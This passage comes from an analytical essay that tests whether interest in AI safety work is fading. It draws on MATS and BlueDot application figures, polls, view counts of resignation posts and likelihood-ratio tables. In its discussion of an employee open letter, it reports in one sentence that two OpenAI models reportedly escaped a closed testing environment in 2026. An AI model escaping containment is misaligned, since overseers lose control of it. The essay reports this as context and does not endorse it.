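| 18 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), o3 (April) | +23% |
| 2 October 2025 | GPT-5 (August) | +48% |
| 18 January 2026 | Gemini 3 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | +52%, or –3% if first-stage applications are the right comparison |

There is no obvious relationship between model releases and growth in applications. Claude 3 drew less public attention than GPT-4, yet the round that followed it had a larger increase in applications than any other round before 2026. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, one day after MATS opened applications for winter 2024–25, yet applications grew less in that round than in the previous one.

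MATS takes applications only twice a year, which is too infrequent to isolate the effect of one release. Between the deadlines of October 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI announced and then released o3, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *AI 2027* came out. MATS has a single application count for the whole period. If applications rose by 100, one of these events might have added all 100, or one might have added 300 while habituation to the others took away 200. Every round also had a notable release nearby, so none can serve as a baseline.

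Daily application figures from MATS would not help much either. People tend to apply just before a deadline, so a release in the last week of a round would appear to cause a rush that was coming anyway. A third round each year adds a data point, but MATS launched it together with two new tracks, in biosecurity and in founding organizations, and any change in the total could come from those.

BlueDot is better placed to do this because it receives hundreds of applications a week and runs courses all year. It could compare applications in the two weeks before each major release with those in the two weeks after, allowing for its own deadlines and advertising. If each release brought a smaller rise than the last, that would be fairly direct evidence of habituation, even if total applications kept growing.

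Such a comparison would also have to allow for how many people noticed the release. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, some researchers called it a breakthrough. But as TIME pointed out, many mainstream news sites did not mention it in the following weeks, and headlines around that time suggested that AI progress was slowing. People can't become habituated to a release they haven't heard about. YouGov found its lowest level of public concern in the same month. Although Americans were hearing more about AI in general, those who weren't alarmed by o3 may not have known about it.

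People who already followed the field did know about o3. If they are the ones who apply to fellowships, o3 should have been a strong stimulus for them, so the slower growth in the MATS round that closed in April 2025 is a little surprising. But so much else differed between the rounds that the slower growth is too weak a sign to support a conclusion.

### Applicants are not the public

MATS gets about 2,000 applications in a good round, while the United States alone has more than 260 million adults. If applications double from 1,000 to 2,000, the extra 1,000 people equal about 0.0004% of American adults. A ten-point fall in a national poll represents about 26 million adults, so the number of applicants could multiply many times over without noticeably changing the poll.

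Applicants are also self-selected. They have enough interest to fill out long forms, enough free time to do a fellowship, and often some training in computer science. They don't represent the government officials who might regulate AI or the people who work at AI companies. Those groups encounter AI differently. A company researcher, for example, may use new models every day, months before anyone else, which gives them many more chances to get used to the technology.

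*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. The letter asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers had plainly not stopped caring, but they chose to sign, so their number doesn't show how their colleagues felt. The letter also followed an alarming incident, which is a different stimulus from another model release.

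Lichtenberg also compared the number of views for three similar posts by people leaving AI companies over safety:

| Date | Person and company | Views |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | more than 100 million within days |

The first two figures look like habituation, since Sharma's warning was much like Leike's but got about a sixth of the views. The third figure is hard to reconcile with this, because Coxon's warning should have done worse still if the public had simply tired of such warnings. Politicians also responded within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

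Something other than repetition evidently had an effect. Lichtenberg suggests that a growing backlash against data centers had prepared people to hear bad news about AI. Opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned, and by September at least 71% of respondents in two polls opposed having one nearby. Lichtenberg also discusses "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. In such a cascade, a post can spread widely because of early luck with a website's algorithm. View counts also include people who scrolled past the post and repeat views by the same person.

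Three posts can't establish a trend, and people were responding to warnings rather than new models. But the posts show that a weak response in one year doesn't mean the public has permanently lost interest. They also came too late to affect more than a few of the application figures, so any effect of Coxon's post on recruitment will appear mostly in 2027.

### How much each claim loses

"Growth counts against habituation" could mean several things, and the evidence is much stronger against some of them than others. One way to distinguish them is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the claim unchanged, while a ratio of 1/10 reduces them to a tenth of what they were.

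The evidence considered here is that applications to most safety programs grew substantially between 2023 and 2025. The probabilities in the table are rough judgments, and other people could reasonably choose different ones. The last column assumes that someone gave each claim a 50% chance of being true before seeing the figures.

| Claim | Chance of such growth if true | Chance of such growth if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
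|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in safety work collapsed | 2% | 60% | 1/30 | 3% |
| Interest in safety work slipped a little | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 25% |
| Individuals respond less to each release | 50% | 60% | 5/6 | 45% |
| The public lost interest in AI risk | 40% | 60% | 2/3 | 40% |

The growth in applications is very hard to reconcile with a collapse in interest. The harshest corrections to MATS's figures, for repeat applications, AI writing and other causes, give slightly fewer applicants in summer 2025 than in summer 2023. For interest to have halved, those causes would have had to multiply applications more than sixfold in two years. A delayed response to the attention peak could explain part of such an increase, but probably not enough of it, especially in late 2025.

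The evidence counts less against a slight decline in interest. The same corrections can account for nearly all of the growth, so the totals might not show a loss of a tenth or a fifth of interested people. The evidence makes such a decline less likely, but someone who had good reason to believe in it beforehand could reasonably still do so.

The likelihood ratio for individual habituation is close to 1. In the worked model, applications can grow just as fast when everyone habituates, provided that new people keep hearing about AI. New people did keep hearing about it, so growth was only slightly less likely if individuals were habituating. The growth of MATS and BlueDot should therefore lower confidence in individual habituation only slightly.

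The pipeline figures are also a poor guide to public concern about extinction, which fell in 2024 while MATS applications doubled. Polls are much more direct evidence of whether the public has habituated. Concern in YouGov's polls had recovered by mid-2025, which would have been quite unlikely if the public had lost interest for good.

Growth at BlueDot, MATS and GovAI together is stronger evidence against the first claim than growth at one of them, but we can't simply multiply their ratios. If each ratio were 1/30, the product would be 1/27,000, which would greatly overstate the evidence because the three are not independent. Many of the same people apply to all three programs, and all of them can use the same chatbots to write their answers. BlueDot's advertising can also bring in people who later apply to MATS. So even if interest had collapsed, growth at the other two would be less surprising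 once we knew that MATS had grown.

### What fading would have looked like

Evidence can count against fading interest only if a different result would have counted in favor of it. The clearest sign of fading would have been completed applications falling twice in a row at a program that kept the same season, form and publicity. If that had a 50% chance of happening when interest was fading and a 5% chance otherwise, seeing it would have made the odds of fading ten times as high. Unfilled funded places or a growing share of fellows leaving for other work would also have been strong signs.

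None of these has turned up in the published figures, which is somewhat reassuring, even though programs choose what to publish.

There were a few signs of weaker growth. ARENA's applications fell by 15% in June 2025, and BlueDot trained far fewer people that year than the 5,000 it had expected. The number of new safety organizations dropped. By one reading of the figures, applications to MATS for summer 2026 were slightly below the previous summer's. Each of these signs can be explained without a loss of interest, for example by an early deadline or an incomplete count, so none makes fading interest much more likely. But they all come from 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, when a delayed loss of interest would have started to show, so they shouldn't be ignored.

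The number of recent arrivals would be better evidence than any of these totals. MATS already asks applicants how long they have been engaged with AI safety. If it kept the form the same, it could publish how many applicants in each January round had been engaged for less than a year. If that number fell twice, it would suggest that interest was fading, even if people who had been waiting since 2023 kept the total rising.
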